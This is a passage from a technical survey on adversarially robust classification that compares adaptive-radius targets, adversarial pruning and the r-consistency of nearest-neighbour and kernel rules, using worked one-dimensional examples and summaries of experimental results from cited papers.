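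Some regularity condition is therefore necessary. The earlier version of the paper assumes that η is continuous when it defines neighbourhood-preserving regions for general distributions. If η is continuous and η(x) is below 1/2, then η is also below 1/2 at all nearby points of the support, so x is at a positive distance from M₊ and g\* labels it correctly. The published version states the definitions and Theorems 4 and 5 for any distribution, without this assumption. Continuity appears only in an appendix lemma for the convergence results, where Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute it to a definition whose number is missing.

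The classifier g\* can work well even when η is not continuous. For example, if clean labels switch from −1 to +1 at a single point of an interval, η jumps from 0 to 1, but g\* still makes no errors. For Theorem 4, it is enough that almost every input with Bayes label −1 lies at some positive distance, however small, from the set of inputs with Bayes label +1.

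## Other targets that adapt the radius or put accuracy first

Chowdhury and Urner proposed a classifier very similar to g\* in 2021 and kept it in the published version of their paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). Their *margin-canonical Bayes predictor*, h, outputs the Bayes label everywhere on the support and uses g\*'s nearest-class rule only outside it, breaking ties arbitrarily. So h stays fully accurate even when the classes interleave, while g\* can fail there. They assume that label ties (η = 1/2) have probability zero. On the three clusters, h and g\* are the same classifier.

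(They define each class as the region where *all* Bayes classifiers output its label. Taken literally, this region is empty for a continuous distribution, because some Bayes classifier outputs the other label at any given point. They presumably mean the points of the support with η above or below 1/2.)

### The adaptive robust loss

The difference from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri lies in the score. Chowdhury and Urner require a classifier f to be constant on every ball around an input on which h is constant. In terms of the robustness radius ρ, the *adaptive robust loss* on a labelled example (x, y) is

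1 if f(x) ≠ y or ρ(f, x) < ρ(h, x), and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's 2018 target, which requires robustness wherever the Bayes classifier is robust, has the same form but uses one fixed r, while the target here covers every radius at once. Because h always passes the radius test, which is defined by h itself, its average loss is the Bayes error, and no classifier can do better.

These balls differ from the regions V_x. For the input 2.2, at the right edge of cluster B, the ball runs from 1.1 to 3.3 and V_x from 1.6 to 4.1, so neither contains the other. The ball reaches the boundary on the left and, because it is centred on the input, stops at the same distance on the right. V_x reaches the boundary on the right but stops short of the one on the left.

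This changes which classifiers are optimal. No ball around an input in B or C contains a point between 3.3 and 4.1, so a classifier can put its boundary anywhere in that interval and have zero loss. The regions V_x allow only 4.1. The adaptive robust loss is therefore the same for the boundary at 4.1 as for the one at 3.3, which gives C more room without reducing any radius in B.

The loss is also very sensitive to small errors in the boundary. If a classifier puts the boundary between A and B at 1.1001 instead of 1.1, every input in B loses 0.0001 of its radius, so they all fail the test and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5. If the boundary is slightly to the left of 1.1, every input in A fails instead, and the loss is at least 0.2. The 1-NN boundary converges to 1.1 but almost never equals it, so its adaptive robust loss almost always stays at or above 0.2, however much data it has. Bhattacharjee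 and Chaudhuri avoid this problem by requiring robustness only on slightly shrunken regions.

### Balls drawn from the data

A learner doesn't know h, so Chowdhury and Urner also give a version that needs only a training set. They draw a ball around each example, with a radius of c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The *empirical c-adaptive robust loss* is the share of examples whose ball contains a point that the classifier labels differently from the example. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels can't overlap, because their radii sum to at most the distance between their centres.

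With c = 1/2 and clean labels, the radii approach half of each input's distance to the other class. At the left edge of A this gives 0.6, while h has a radius of 1.1 there, so the empirical requirement is weaker than the one it replaces. Label noise makes the mismatch much worse. If inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and η = 0.9 everywhere, h is constant and its radius is infinite. But among 1,000 examples about 100 are negative, so a typical positive example is about 0.005 from the nearest negative one and gets a ball of radius 0.0025. These radii shrink toward zero as the number of examples grows.

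The training method draws m random points from each ball, gives them the label of the ball's centre, and trains as usual on the enlarged data set. Any consistent rule is conjectured to stay consistent under this augmentation if c is at most 1/2, and this has been proved for 1-NN with c = 1/2 and deterministic labels.

The proof starts with a radius r so small that at most a fraction ε of inputs lie within r of h's boundary. It then divides the unit cube of inputs into cells of diameter r/3. With enough data, the cells without any examples hold at most ε of the probability. Any other input x shares its cell with some example u. If u and x have different labels, x is close to the boundary.

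Now suppose u has the right label, but 1-NN misclassifies x because the ball around an opposite example v is closer to x than u is. Some point of that ball is within r/3 of x, and therefore within 2r/3 of u. The ball's radius is at most half the distance from v to u, so u is at least one radius away from the ball. The radius is therefore at most 2r/3, so v is within r/3 + 2r/3 = r of x. 1-NN thus makes this mistake only on inputs near the boundary, which have probability at most ε.

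Altogether the error is at most 2ε. (The theorem states ε, but the proof allows ε for each kind of mistake.) In d dimensions, the argument needs about

n = (3√d / r)ᵈ / (e ε δ)

examples to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where e is 2.718…. For d = 2, r = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 265,000. Chowdhury and Urner say that the proof also covers balls replaced by random points, but this requires the original examples to stay in the training set. Their definition of the augmented set leaves them out, while their experiments keep them. The theorem is in any case about accuracy, and doesn't show that the adaptive robust loss falls.

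In small experiments, Chowdhury and Urner trained neural networks with two hidden layers of ten units on points from five figures in the plane, and added four random points for each of 1,000 examples. The adaptive balls used c = 2/3, outside the theorem's range. The table gives each network's adaptive robust loss, estimated by testing ten random points around each input.

| Figure | No augmentation | Best fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
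|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 0.288 | 0.169 | 0.140 |
| S-figure | 0.352 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| NNN | 0.384 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Circles | 0.448 | 0.178 | 0.254 |
| Boxes | 0.343 | 0.223 | 0.208 |

Adaptive augmentation also had the lowest or joint lowest error on every figure except the S-figure, where its error was 1.7%, compared with 1.6% for the best fixed radius. On six small real data sets, it again had the lowest or joint lowest error, but the error rates in its three outright wins correspond to a lead of one test example. It had the lowest adaptive robust loss on only two of the six. These losses are probably too low, because random test points are much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack. The practical advantage of adaptive augmentation is that nobody has to search for a good fixed radius.

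### The most astute of the accurate classifiers

Accurate classifiers can be more robust than g\* in some places, so another possible target is the classifier with the highest astuteness at radius r among those with the Bayes accuracy.

In the three-cluster example at r = 0.5, a fully accurate classifier can put the boundary b between A and B anywhere from 1 to 1.2. Its astuteness is 1.05 − 0.3b, which is highest at b = 1, where it equals 0.75, compared with 0.72 for g\*. But this leaves no margin at the right edge of A, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the predicted label there.

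Whether that is better than a boundary at 1.1 depends on the attack. If the attacker's reach is 0.1, the boundary at 1 gives an astuteness of 0.98 and g\* gives 1. The two are equal at a reach of 0.14, and beyond that the boundary at 1 does better. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, recommend plotting the loss under attack at every radius instead of reporting it at one. That is more informative, but when two curves cross, as they do here, someone still has to decide which radii matter.

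Requiring full accuracy can also be expensive. A softer target maximises the weighted score

λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × astuteness,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this gives the r-optimal classifier, which has its boundary at 0.7 when r = 0.5. Moving the boundary to the right by a small distance t, up to 1, raises accuracy by 0.2t and lowers astuteness by 0.3t. The move is worthwhile if

0.2λ > 0.3(1 − λ), that is, if λ > 0.6.

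So the boundary stays at 0.7 for any weight below 0.6 and jumps to 1 for weights above 0.6. It never goes further into the gap, because that would lower astuteness without raising accuracy. The weight can be read as the share of inputs that arrive unaltered, so 0.6 corresponds to the threshold of 40% attacked inputs calculated earlier.

The weighted target also handles the stray cluster better, the 0.001 of the data just to the left of C. Labelling it correctly raises accuracy by 0.001 but lowers astuteness by 0.12, so it raises the weighted score only if λ is above 0.992.

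*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses a more realistic version with many attack sizes. It scores classifiers by "expected robustness", their average accuracy when the attack size is random. If the attack size in the three-cluster example is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the best boundary is at 0.9, with a score of 0.910. The boundary at 1 scores 0.905, the r-optimal boundary at 0.7 scores 0.890, and g\* scores 0.888. Unlike weighting two attack sizes, averaging over this range gives a compromise boundary.

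Weighted objectives are common in practice. TRADES, a widely used method, trains neural networks on the ordinary loss plus β times a penalty for predictions that change under attack. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising β from 3 to 9 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised accuracy under a standard 20-step attack from 50.2% to 53.1%. Changing the weights doesn't always trade one kind of accuracy for the other. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network against several attack sizes and varies how often unaltered images appear in training. Increasing their weight from 1 to 2 improved accuracy on them for both networks tested on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the largest attack rose by 1.4 points for the smaller network and fell by 1.6 for the larger one.

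### An attacker who may not cross the Bayes boundary

Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, put accuracy first by restricting the adversary. Their "sensible" adversary can move an input by at most r, and only to points where the Bayes classifier still outputs the observed label. If the Bayes classifier misclassifies the original example, the adversary leaves it unchanged. This adversary therefore does not increase the Bayes classifier's error, so the Bayes classifier is optimal.

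Putting accuracy first can lower astuteness against an ordinary attacker. In one example, inputs fill the unit square, with one class on the left half and the other on the right. The right-hand class has 80% of the data, and r = 0.1. The Bayes classifier has accuracy 1 and astuteness 0.80. The r-optimal classifier moves the boundary 0.1 to the left, which lowers accuracy to 0.96 and raises astuteness to 0.92.

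Unlike the adaptive robust loss, this target never requires robustness beyond r. But it is defined using a particular Bayes classifier, and there are many to choose from when the data have gaps. Each choice of labels in a gap defines a different adversary and is optimal against it, so the target doesn't determine where in a gap the boundary should go.

### Whether the data can set the radius

The main objection to every adaptive radius is that how far an attacker can move an input depends on practical limits, such as the size of a sticker or how many words a spammer can change, rather than on the distance between classes. These targets require the least protection where the classes are closest, which is where an attacker would most like to start. The required radius can also change when the attacker hasn't. After the stray cluster appears next to C, the adaptive robust loss requires only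 the much smaller radius of g\* there.

Defenders of adaptive radii reply that a classifier is not wrong to change its label if the true class has changed too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this happens at radii researchers use. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set, by up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked people to label the results. People gave a new label to 88% of the images altered by hand and 37% of those altered by an automated method.

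They then tested a network proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any change of this size. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The network's astuteness was excellent, but its robustness caused it to mislabel the other examples.

This is good evidence against a fixed radius that is too large, but it doesn't show that the class changes halfway between the two groups of data, as adaptive targets assume. Tramèr and colleagues point out that pixel distance matches human judgement poorly. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as random noise that leaves the bird recognisable. No radius around that photograph separates the harmless changes from those that alter the class. A distance measure that did separate them would let a nearest-neighbour rule classify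 everything correctly, so finding one is as hard as the original task.

The reply also fails for small attacks. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually limit attacks to changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Kim and Wang note that such changes don't noticeably alter the class, although robust training still reduces accuracy. They attribute this partly to networks that are too small to be both accurate and robust. A prediction that changes under an attack of this size is an error, so an adaptive target that excuses it is too lenient.

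*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also blames the definition of robust error. It replaces the requirement of a constant answer around each input with "local equivariance", which lets the output change with the input. This avoids choosing a radius within which the output must stay constant, but someone must still specify how the right answer varies.

### Per-example radii in neural networks

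Researchers tried different radii for different training examples before the theory above existed. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman suspected that a uniform radius distorts the boundary around examples close to another class. Giving each example its own radius improved accuracy on unaltered images, with a drop in robustness that they describe as marginal. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two related methods, max-margin adversarial training by Ding and colleagues and customized adversarial training by Cheng and colleagues.

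Training with a large uniform radius can lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast training method, this accuracy fell from 87.9% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 as the training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

Per-example radii don't reliably remove that trade-off. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Max-margin training reached 60.6% accuracy without an attack and 18.4% under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks. Their own run of standard training with a uniform radius reached 56.6% and 25.0%, so max-margin training was 4 points higher without an attack but more than 6 points lower under AutoAttack.

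They also tested which examples need the full radius. They cut the training radius to 0.8/255 or zero for the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images whose predicted label an attack of only 0.8/255 could change. This hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduced radius improved its accuracy. Cutting the radius for all the other images badly damaged robustness. This seems to conflict with *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), which saves computing time by attacking mainly the examples closest to the boundary, on the grounds that they matter most for robustness.

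Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, set radii between 4/255 and 12/255, with larger radii for examples that the network classifies more confidently. Removing this feature lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.7% to 81.7%, and accuracy under a 10-step attack from 60.4% to 59.5%. The full method beat an earlier fast method, TDAT, by 4 points under the 10-step attack, but by only 0.02 points under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

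Both 2026 papers vary the radius during training but test every image at the same radius, 8/255. They use adaptive radii to raise accuracy and astuteness at that fixed radius, rather than to match g\* or minimise the adaptive robust loss.

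## Learning rules that reach the r-optimal classifier

A learner doesn't know η or the support, so it has to approach the r-optimal classifier from training examples alone. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a rule r-consistent if it manages this for every distribution. Precisely, for any ε, δ and γ above zero, however small, there must be a sample size N such that, with N or more examples, the rule produces with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier f satisfying

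A(f, r − γ) ≥ A_max(r) − ε.

Here A(f, r − γ) is the astuteness of f at radius r − γ, and A_max(r) is the highest astuteness of any classifier at radius r. The criterion depends only on the astuteness score, not on which classifier attains it.

### Why the definition gives up some radius

Without the slack γ, some sensible rules would fail even though their decision boundaries approach the optimal one. Suppose 10% of the data are at 0 with label −1, 90% are at 0.2 with label +1, and r = 0.1. A threshold at exactly 0.1 has astuteness 1, if a differently labelled input at distance exactly r doesn't count against robustness. A kernel vote with K(t) = exp(−t²) and bandwidth h puts its boundary at about 0.1 − 5.5h², slightly left of the middle because there are more positive examples. The boundary is at 0.086 for h = 0.05 and 0.0995 for h = 0.01. It approaches 0.1 as h shrinks but never reaches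 it, so an attacker can always flip the negative point, and astuteness at r = 0.1 stays at 0.9. At a radius of 0.099, astuteness is 1 once h falls below about 0.013.

The best astuteness can also be unstable. In Kim and Kwon's three-class example, the points lie exactly 2r apart, and moving one of them even slightly farther from the others raises the best astuteness from 1/3 to 2/3.

The best classifier also changes abruptly. Where the attacker can bring all three original points together, it must output each class with probability 1/3, but after any shift, however small, it must never output the shifted point's class there. So if the inputs carry even a tiny measurement error, no amount of data is enough to determine the best score at a reach of exactly r. At a reach slightly below r, the attacker cannot bring any two of the three points together in either version, so a classifier can protect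 them all and have astuteness 1. The definition of r-consistency requires much less than this, because it compares the score at r − γ with the best score at r.

Kim and Kwon instead remove the jump with their smooth attack cost, which lets them bound how far the classifier that is best on the training set falls short of the best one for the distribution. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected shortfall is at most of order 1/√n in one dimension and n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as much data. These rates hold for the smooth attack cost, not for a hard limit at r.

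### Stone's conditions and a stricter one

For ordinary accuracy, Stone's theorem gives three conditions on the weights of a voting rule, all for a randomly drawn input X:

1. For some constant c and every non-negative function with a finite average, the expected weighted average of the function over the training inputs is at most c times its ordinary average.
2. For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight on examples farther than a from X goes to zero.
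3. The expected largest single weight goes to zero.

Condition 1 stops the rule from relying too heavily on a few unusual examples. Conditions 2 and 3 generalize the locality and precision requirements for k-NN. A rule that meets all three for every distribution is universally consistent.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri need only one condition when the distribution is r-separated. For every pair of distances 0 < a < b,

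E [ sup over x′ in B(X, a) of the total weight at x′ on examples farther than b from x′ ] → 0.

Stone's condition 2 requires the vote to be local at the input X, and this condition extends that requirement to every point to which an attacker with reach a could move X. Conditions 1 and 3 are not needed because r-separated data have no label noise to average away. Condition 2 alone is enough for ordinary consistency on such data.

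To see why the stricter condition gives astuteness, suppose an attacker moves a positive input x to x′, at most r − γ away. Every negative example is more than 2r from x, so it is more than r + γ from x′. With a = r − γ and b = r, the condition makes the total weight on examples farther than r from x′ small, say below 1/3. Those examples include all the negative ones, so the positive examples have most of the weight and the classifier labels x′ positive.

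This also explains where γ comes from. Inside a gap, x′ may be almost r − γ from the nearest example, so the vote has to reach at least that far, and b must be larger than a.

The condition concerns an average over X, while astuteness requires the vote to be correct around almost every input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri connect the two by covering nearly all of the probability with finitely many small balls. If the vote were wrong at some x′ near one of these balls, an attacker could move any input in the ball to x′, and the average couldn't be close to zero.

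Nearest neighbours meet the condition whenever k/n → 0, even with k = 1. Each small ball eventually contains more than k examples, so the k nearest examples to any x′ within a of an input in that ball all lie within b of x′. The condition is stricter than necessary in the earlier example, with positives on 0 to 0.25 and negatives on 0.5 to 1. If k is a fixed share q of the data, the boundary converges to 0.375 + q/8, so at r = 0.1 the limiting astuteness is still 1 for any q below 0.2.

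Kernel votes meet the condition if the bandwidth h → 0 and, for every c > 1, K(ct)/K(t) → 0 as t grows. The kernel K must therefore fall faster than any power of distance, as exp(−t²) and exp(−t) do. When h is small, an example then has almost no weight compared with one that is slightly closer.

A rule whose kernel decays more slowly than the Gaussian can be accurate without reaching the r-optimal classifier. Suppose 10% of the data are at −1 with label −1 and 90% are at 1 with label +1. With K(t) = 1/(1 + t²), the ratio of the two points' weights at any location between them approaches a fixed value as h shrinks, because each weight is nearly proportional to one over the squared distance to its point. The boundary converges to −0.5 instead of 0. This rule labels both points correctly, but at r = 0.6 its astuteness is 0.9, compared with 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

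### Consistent rules that fail

The histogram rule fails on the same gap example. The empty cell from 0.25 to 0.5 keeps the default label −1, so the rule's astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0.8, although the best possible is 1.

That figure holds if the classes are equally common and the attacker can't move inputs outside the interval from 0 to 1. If the attacker can, inputs moved below 0 fall outside every cell and also get the label −1, which lowers astuteness to 0.6.

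The failure also occurs when no cell edge falls exactly at 0.25. Suppose the starting cell runs from −0.1 to 1.1, each cell may hold up to √n examples, and the attacker again stays between 0 and 1. Ignoring sampling variation, astuteness falls from 0.90 with 100 examples to 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.81 with 10,000. With more data, the rule cuts the cell around 0.25 more finely, and the boundary moves closer to the positive examples.

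Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also give a kernel that is supposed to be consistent but not r-consistent, using the two points at −1 and 1. The kernel is Gaussian, K(t) = exp(−t²), for t up to a cap and constant beyond it. The printed cap of 0.2 can't be right, because the kernel then never drops below 0.96, so the positive examples outweigh the negative ones even at −1 and the rule isn't accurate.

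A cap of 2 restores the correct label at −1 in the example. The kernel then never falls below exp(−4) ≈ 0.018, so at −1 the negative examples have a total weight proportional to 0.1 and the positive ones only 0.9 × 0.018 ≈ 0.016. But at a distance of 1.34h from −1, the positive examples already outweigh the negative ones. The negative point's robustness radius therefore shrinks to zero with h, and astuteness at r = 0.3 falls to 0.9 while accuracy stays at 1.

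Even this kernel is accurate only on special distributions, because distant examples always keep some weight. A better example is the classical moving window, which gives equal weight to every example within distance h and none to the rest. It is universally consistent under the usual conditions on h, but in the gap between the two points the window is soon empty and the rule must use a default label. If that label is −1, astuteness at r = 0.3 is 0.1.

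### Adversarial pruning

When classes overlap or lie close together, Yang and colleagues first prune the training set, deleting as few examples as possible to make it r-separated. They build a conflict graph in which every training example is a vertex and an edge joins two examples if they have different labels and are at most 2r apart. The deleted examples must include at least one end of every edge, so the smallest set they can delete is a minimum vertex cover of the graph.

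With two labels, every edge joins a positive and a negative example, so the graph is bipartite and the smallest cover is easy to find. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, so any cover must contain at least one end of each edge in it. In a bipartite graph, the smallest cover has as many vertices as the largest matching has edges, and it can be derived from that matching. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the matching in time proportional to m√n for n examples and m edges. If each example has only a few conflicts, the running time grows roughly as n^(3/2).

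We can prune six examples on a line by hand. With r = 0.5, two examples conflict if they have different labels and are at most 1 apart.

| Example | Position | Label | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1 | b |
| b | 0.7 | −1 | a, c, d |
| c | 1.2 | +1 | b |
| d | 1.5 | +1 | b, e |
| e | 2.3 | −1 | d |
| f | 3.6 | −1 | none |

The edges a–b and d–e share no vertex, so at least two examples must be deleted. Deleting b resolves every conflict except d–e, and deleting either d or e resolves that one. Before pruning, 1-NN has three boundaries, at 0.35, 0.95 and 1.9. After pruning it has only one, at 1.75 if b and d are deleted or at 2.55 if b and e are. Either way, the classifier is astute on exactly the four remaining examples, and no classifier can be astute on more than four of the six.

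For three or more labels, finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. Yang and colleagues point to a greedy method that deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. It picks any remaining conflict, deletes both examples in it, and repeats. In the table it might delete a and b, then d and e, which leaves only c and f. This doesn't lower astuteness here, because 1-NN then has its boundary at 2.4 and is still astute on four examples (a, c, d and f). On other data, deleting more than the minimum can lower astuteness.

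### Why pruning is r-consistent

Yang and colleagues argued that pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier but didn't prove convergence. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved convergence for two labels. They showed that pruning followed by a vote is r-consistent for every distribution if the vote is either k-NN with k/n → 0 or a kernel vote that meets the conditions above.

The proof first bounds the share of training examples that survive pruning. No classifier can be astute at both examples in a conflicting pair, so none can be astute on a larger share of the training set than the share that survives. On a large sample, the r-optimal classifier is astute on a share close to A_max(r), so at least about that share survives. Because the survivors are r-separated, the same argument as before shows that, for almost all of them, the vote is correct at every point within r − γ.

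The remaining step is to show that what holds on the training set also holds for new inputs. If balls of radius γ cover the space, a classifier that is robust at one example with radius r is also robust, with radius r − 2γ, at every other input in the same ball. For this purpose, we only need to know which balls a classifier robustly labels positive and which negative. There are finitely many such patterns, so with enough data the observed share of examples is close to the true probability for all of them at once.

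This last step works for any learning rule, not just for votes. In ordinary learning, high accuracy on the training set is weak evidence of accuracy on new inputs, since 1-NN gets every training example right however noisy the labels are. But high astuteness on a large enough training set does carry over to new inputs, at a slightly smaller radius, so any rule that maximises astuteness on its training set is r-consistent. Pruning followed by 1-NN does this with little computation.

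The amount of data needed depends on the number of balls, s. The lemma in the appendix gives a sample size proportional to s·2^(2s)/ε², which for ten balls and ε = δ = 0.05 is over ten billion. This is far more than necessary, since the argument that follows it requires only about (s + log(1/δ))/ε², or roughly 2,300 examples. But s grows quickly with dimension. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, covering an interval of length 1 takes ten balls of radius 0.05, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion.

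For the three clusters at r = 0.5, pruning a large sample deletes the examples in A between about 0.2 and 1, which are 16% of the data. The 1-NN boundary then lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.2, at 0.7, the same place as the r-optimal classifier's boundary. The boundary between B and C is at 4.1.

Pruning also removes label noise, which is why k = 1 is enough. If η = 0.9 everywhere, every negative example conflicts with nearby positive ones, and the solution that removes the fewest examples is to delete all the negatives. The 1-NN rule then outputs +1 everywhere and reaches the Bayes error of 0.10, compared with 0.18 without pruning.

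A classifier need not converge even when its astuteness approaches the optimum. For uniform inputs with η(x) = x and r = 0.3, the best classifiers are the two constants. Pruning keeps only the label that is more common in the training set, and either label is about equally likely to be the more common one. If two learners each trained on a separate sample of a million examples, there would be about a 50% chance that they disagreed on every input. Both would have astuteness of about 0.5, so the rule is still r-consistent.

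### The 2018 rule

Wang and colleagues had considered this kind of pruning earlier and rejected it, because the largest separated subset can be unstable even for large n. Their own rule decides in advance which examples have to stay. For each training example, it takes a vote among the nearest

k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ²

examples and accepts the result only if the share of positive labels differs from 1/2 by more than Δ. In their experiments Δ was 0.45 and δ was 0.1, so with 2,000 examples about 157 neighbours had to agree almost unanimously. The rule marks an example for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and all examples within r have that same confident label. It then finds the largest separated subset that contains all the marked examples, and runs 1-NN on it.

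Although the procedure is similar, this rule is designed to be robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. The difference appears when two classes touch. Suppose r = 0.2, 40% of the data are negative and spread evenly over 0 to 1, and 60% are positive and spread evenly over 1 to 2.

| Rule | Limiting boundary | Accuracy | Astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule, as intended | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
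| Adversarial pruning, then 1-NN | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The 2018 rule marks the negatives below 0.8 and the positives above 1.2, and these examples keep the boundary at 1. Adversarial pruning has no marked examples to keep the boundary there. It deletes the negatives between 0.6 and 1 because that side has fewer examples per unit of length.

The July 2018 version of the paper requires differently labelled examples to be more than r apart, rather than the intended 2r. With that requirement, the rule only has to clear a strip 0.2 wide, so it removes the negatives between 0.8 and 1 and the boundary ends up at 0.9. An input at 0.78 then has a robustness radius of 0.12, although the Bayes classifier's radius there is 0.22 and by the paper's theorem it should be nearly 0.2. Requiring a separation of 2r puts the boundary back at 1.

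Wang and colleagues compared their rule with ordinary 1-NN and with 1-NN trained on additional attacked examples. Their rule did better than both at every attack size on half-moons and on a data set of abalone ages. On handwritten ones and sevens, it was slightly worse under small attacks and better under large ones. The tests used standard attacks, so stronger ones might have lowered all of these scores.

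### Pruning on real data

As the first section described, astuteness on noise-free half-moons at r = 0.1 approaches 1 for 1-NN and about 0.5 for the histogram. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri repeated the test with noise, which makes the classes overlap. They pruned the data at r = 0.1 and attacked at 0.09, again leaving a little slack in the radius. With noise, astuteness approached 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram. They computed the optimal attack for both classifiers, so a weak attack did not inflate these figures.

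Yang and colleagues ran a broader test on nine two-class data sets. They scaled features to between 0 and 1, measured the size of an attack by its largest change to any feature, and reduced the images to 25 features. The table gives their results for 1-NN after pruning at r = 0.3. The robustness gain is the average distance an attacker must move an input to change a correct prediction, divided by the same average without pruning.

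| Data set | Examples deleted | Robustness gain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 7% | 1.65 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.41 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Forest cover | 29% | 4.38 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes | 33% | 4.69 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 39% | 2.59 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Dresses and sandals | 13% | 1.19 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Fourclass | 32% | 3.09 | 100% | 75.0% |
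| Half-moons | 43% | 2.78 | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 14% | 1.39 | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Accuracy fell by 5 points on average, and more than half of that came from Fourclass. Pruning also made 3-NN, decision trees and random forests more robust on all nine data sets. A tree's splits depend on the labels, so trees aren't weight functions and the consistency theorem doesn't cover them. Pruned 1-NN had a larger gain than the 2018 rule on five data sets and the same gain on four.

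The largest gains need careful interpretation. After pruning, accuracy on the diabetes data is 66.0%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. A nearly constant classifier is hard to attack, so a robustness gain of 4.69 isn't much of an achievement. The gain is also measured only on inputs that the classifier gets right, so it ignores the lost accuracy, which astuteness would include.

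The choice of r = 0.3 also affects the results. On half-moons, pruning at r = 0.1 gives a robustness gain of 2.60 and lowers accuracy by only half a point. Pruning at r = 0.3 raises the gain to 2.78 but lowers accuracy by another 7.5 points.

### How fast a rule can learn

r-consistency gives no hint of how many examples are enough, and no single rate could hold for every distribution. Zhang and colleagues get rates by restricting the distributions. They assume that inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions with a density bounded above and away from zero. They also assume that η has smoothness β, where β = 1 means roughly that η changes at most in proportion to distance, and that the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is at most a multiple of t^α. Finally, αβ must not exceed d, and α times the smaller of β and 1 must not exceed 1.

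Their measure is the excess under attack from the first section, which is the error under attack minus the Bayes error. On the worst distribution that meets the assumptions, the lowest excess any rule can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The n-dependent term is the usual price of learning from a finite sample, and it is the same without an attacker. The term ψ(r) remains even if the learner knows the distribution:

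- if αβ < 1, ψ(r) = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1));
- if αβ = 1 and β > 1, ψ(r) = r log(e/r);
- in the remaining cases, ψ(r) = r.

If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the n-dependent term depends on a harmonic mean of the smoothness values, but ψ(r) depends only on the roughest direction.

The formula gives the sample size beyond which more data help little. With α = β = 1, r = 0.01 and constants ignored, the n-dependent term in two dimensions is 1/√n, which falls to 0.01 at 10,000 examples. In ten dimensions it is n^(−1/6), which takes a trillion examples to fall to 0.01. Most of the excess comes from ordinary learning error until n reaches that size, and from the attacker after that.

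To reach these rates, Zhang and colleagues divide the cube into cells, fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and output +1 where the fit is at least 1/2. The best cell width is of the order of n^(−1/(2β+d)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger. As explained earlier, regions narrower than the second width add more error under attack if they are kept than if they are erased. The full method, ALPHA, can be used without knowing β. It sets some data aside, picks the cell widths with the lowest error under attack on those data, and combines the classifiers from several random splits by majority vote.

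They also quantify the conflict with ordinary accuracy. In one dimension with β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 1/√n, the best excess under attack is of order n^(−3/8), but a rule that must also learn at the best ordinary rate can guarantee only n^(−1/3). Both go to zero, and their ratio is only about 1.8 even with a million examples, again ignoring constants.

On breast cancer data with 569 cases and three features, ALPHA did better than both pruning methods. Its average error over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%, compared with 8.9% for adversarial pruning with k-NN and 9.6% for the 2018 rule. Two adversarial training methods for neural networks had errors of 6.8% and 7.0%. An r-consistent rule can evidently be a poor choice when there are only a few hundred examples.

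Conversely, a rule with the best possible rate need not be r-consistent. The rates hold only up to a constant factor, so at a fixed r the rule's astuteness can stay below the best possible value however much data it gets. For uniform inputs with η(x) = x and r = 0.3, ALPHA considers only cell widths of 1 and 1/2, because widths must be powers of one half and no smaller than r. At either width its fitted polynomials converge to η, so it converges to the threshold at 1/2, which has an astuteness of 0.36. Pruned 1-NN converges to an astuteness of 0.50, the best possible.

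## Learning rules that reach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier

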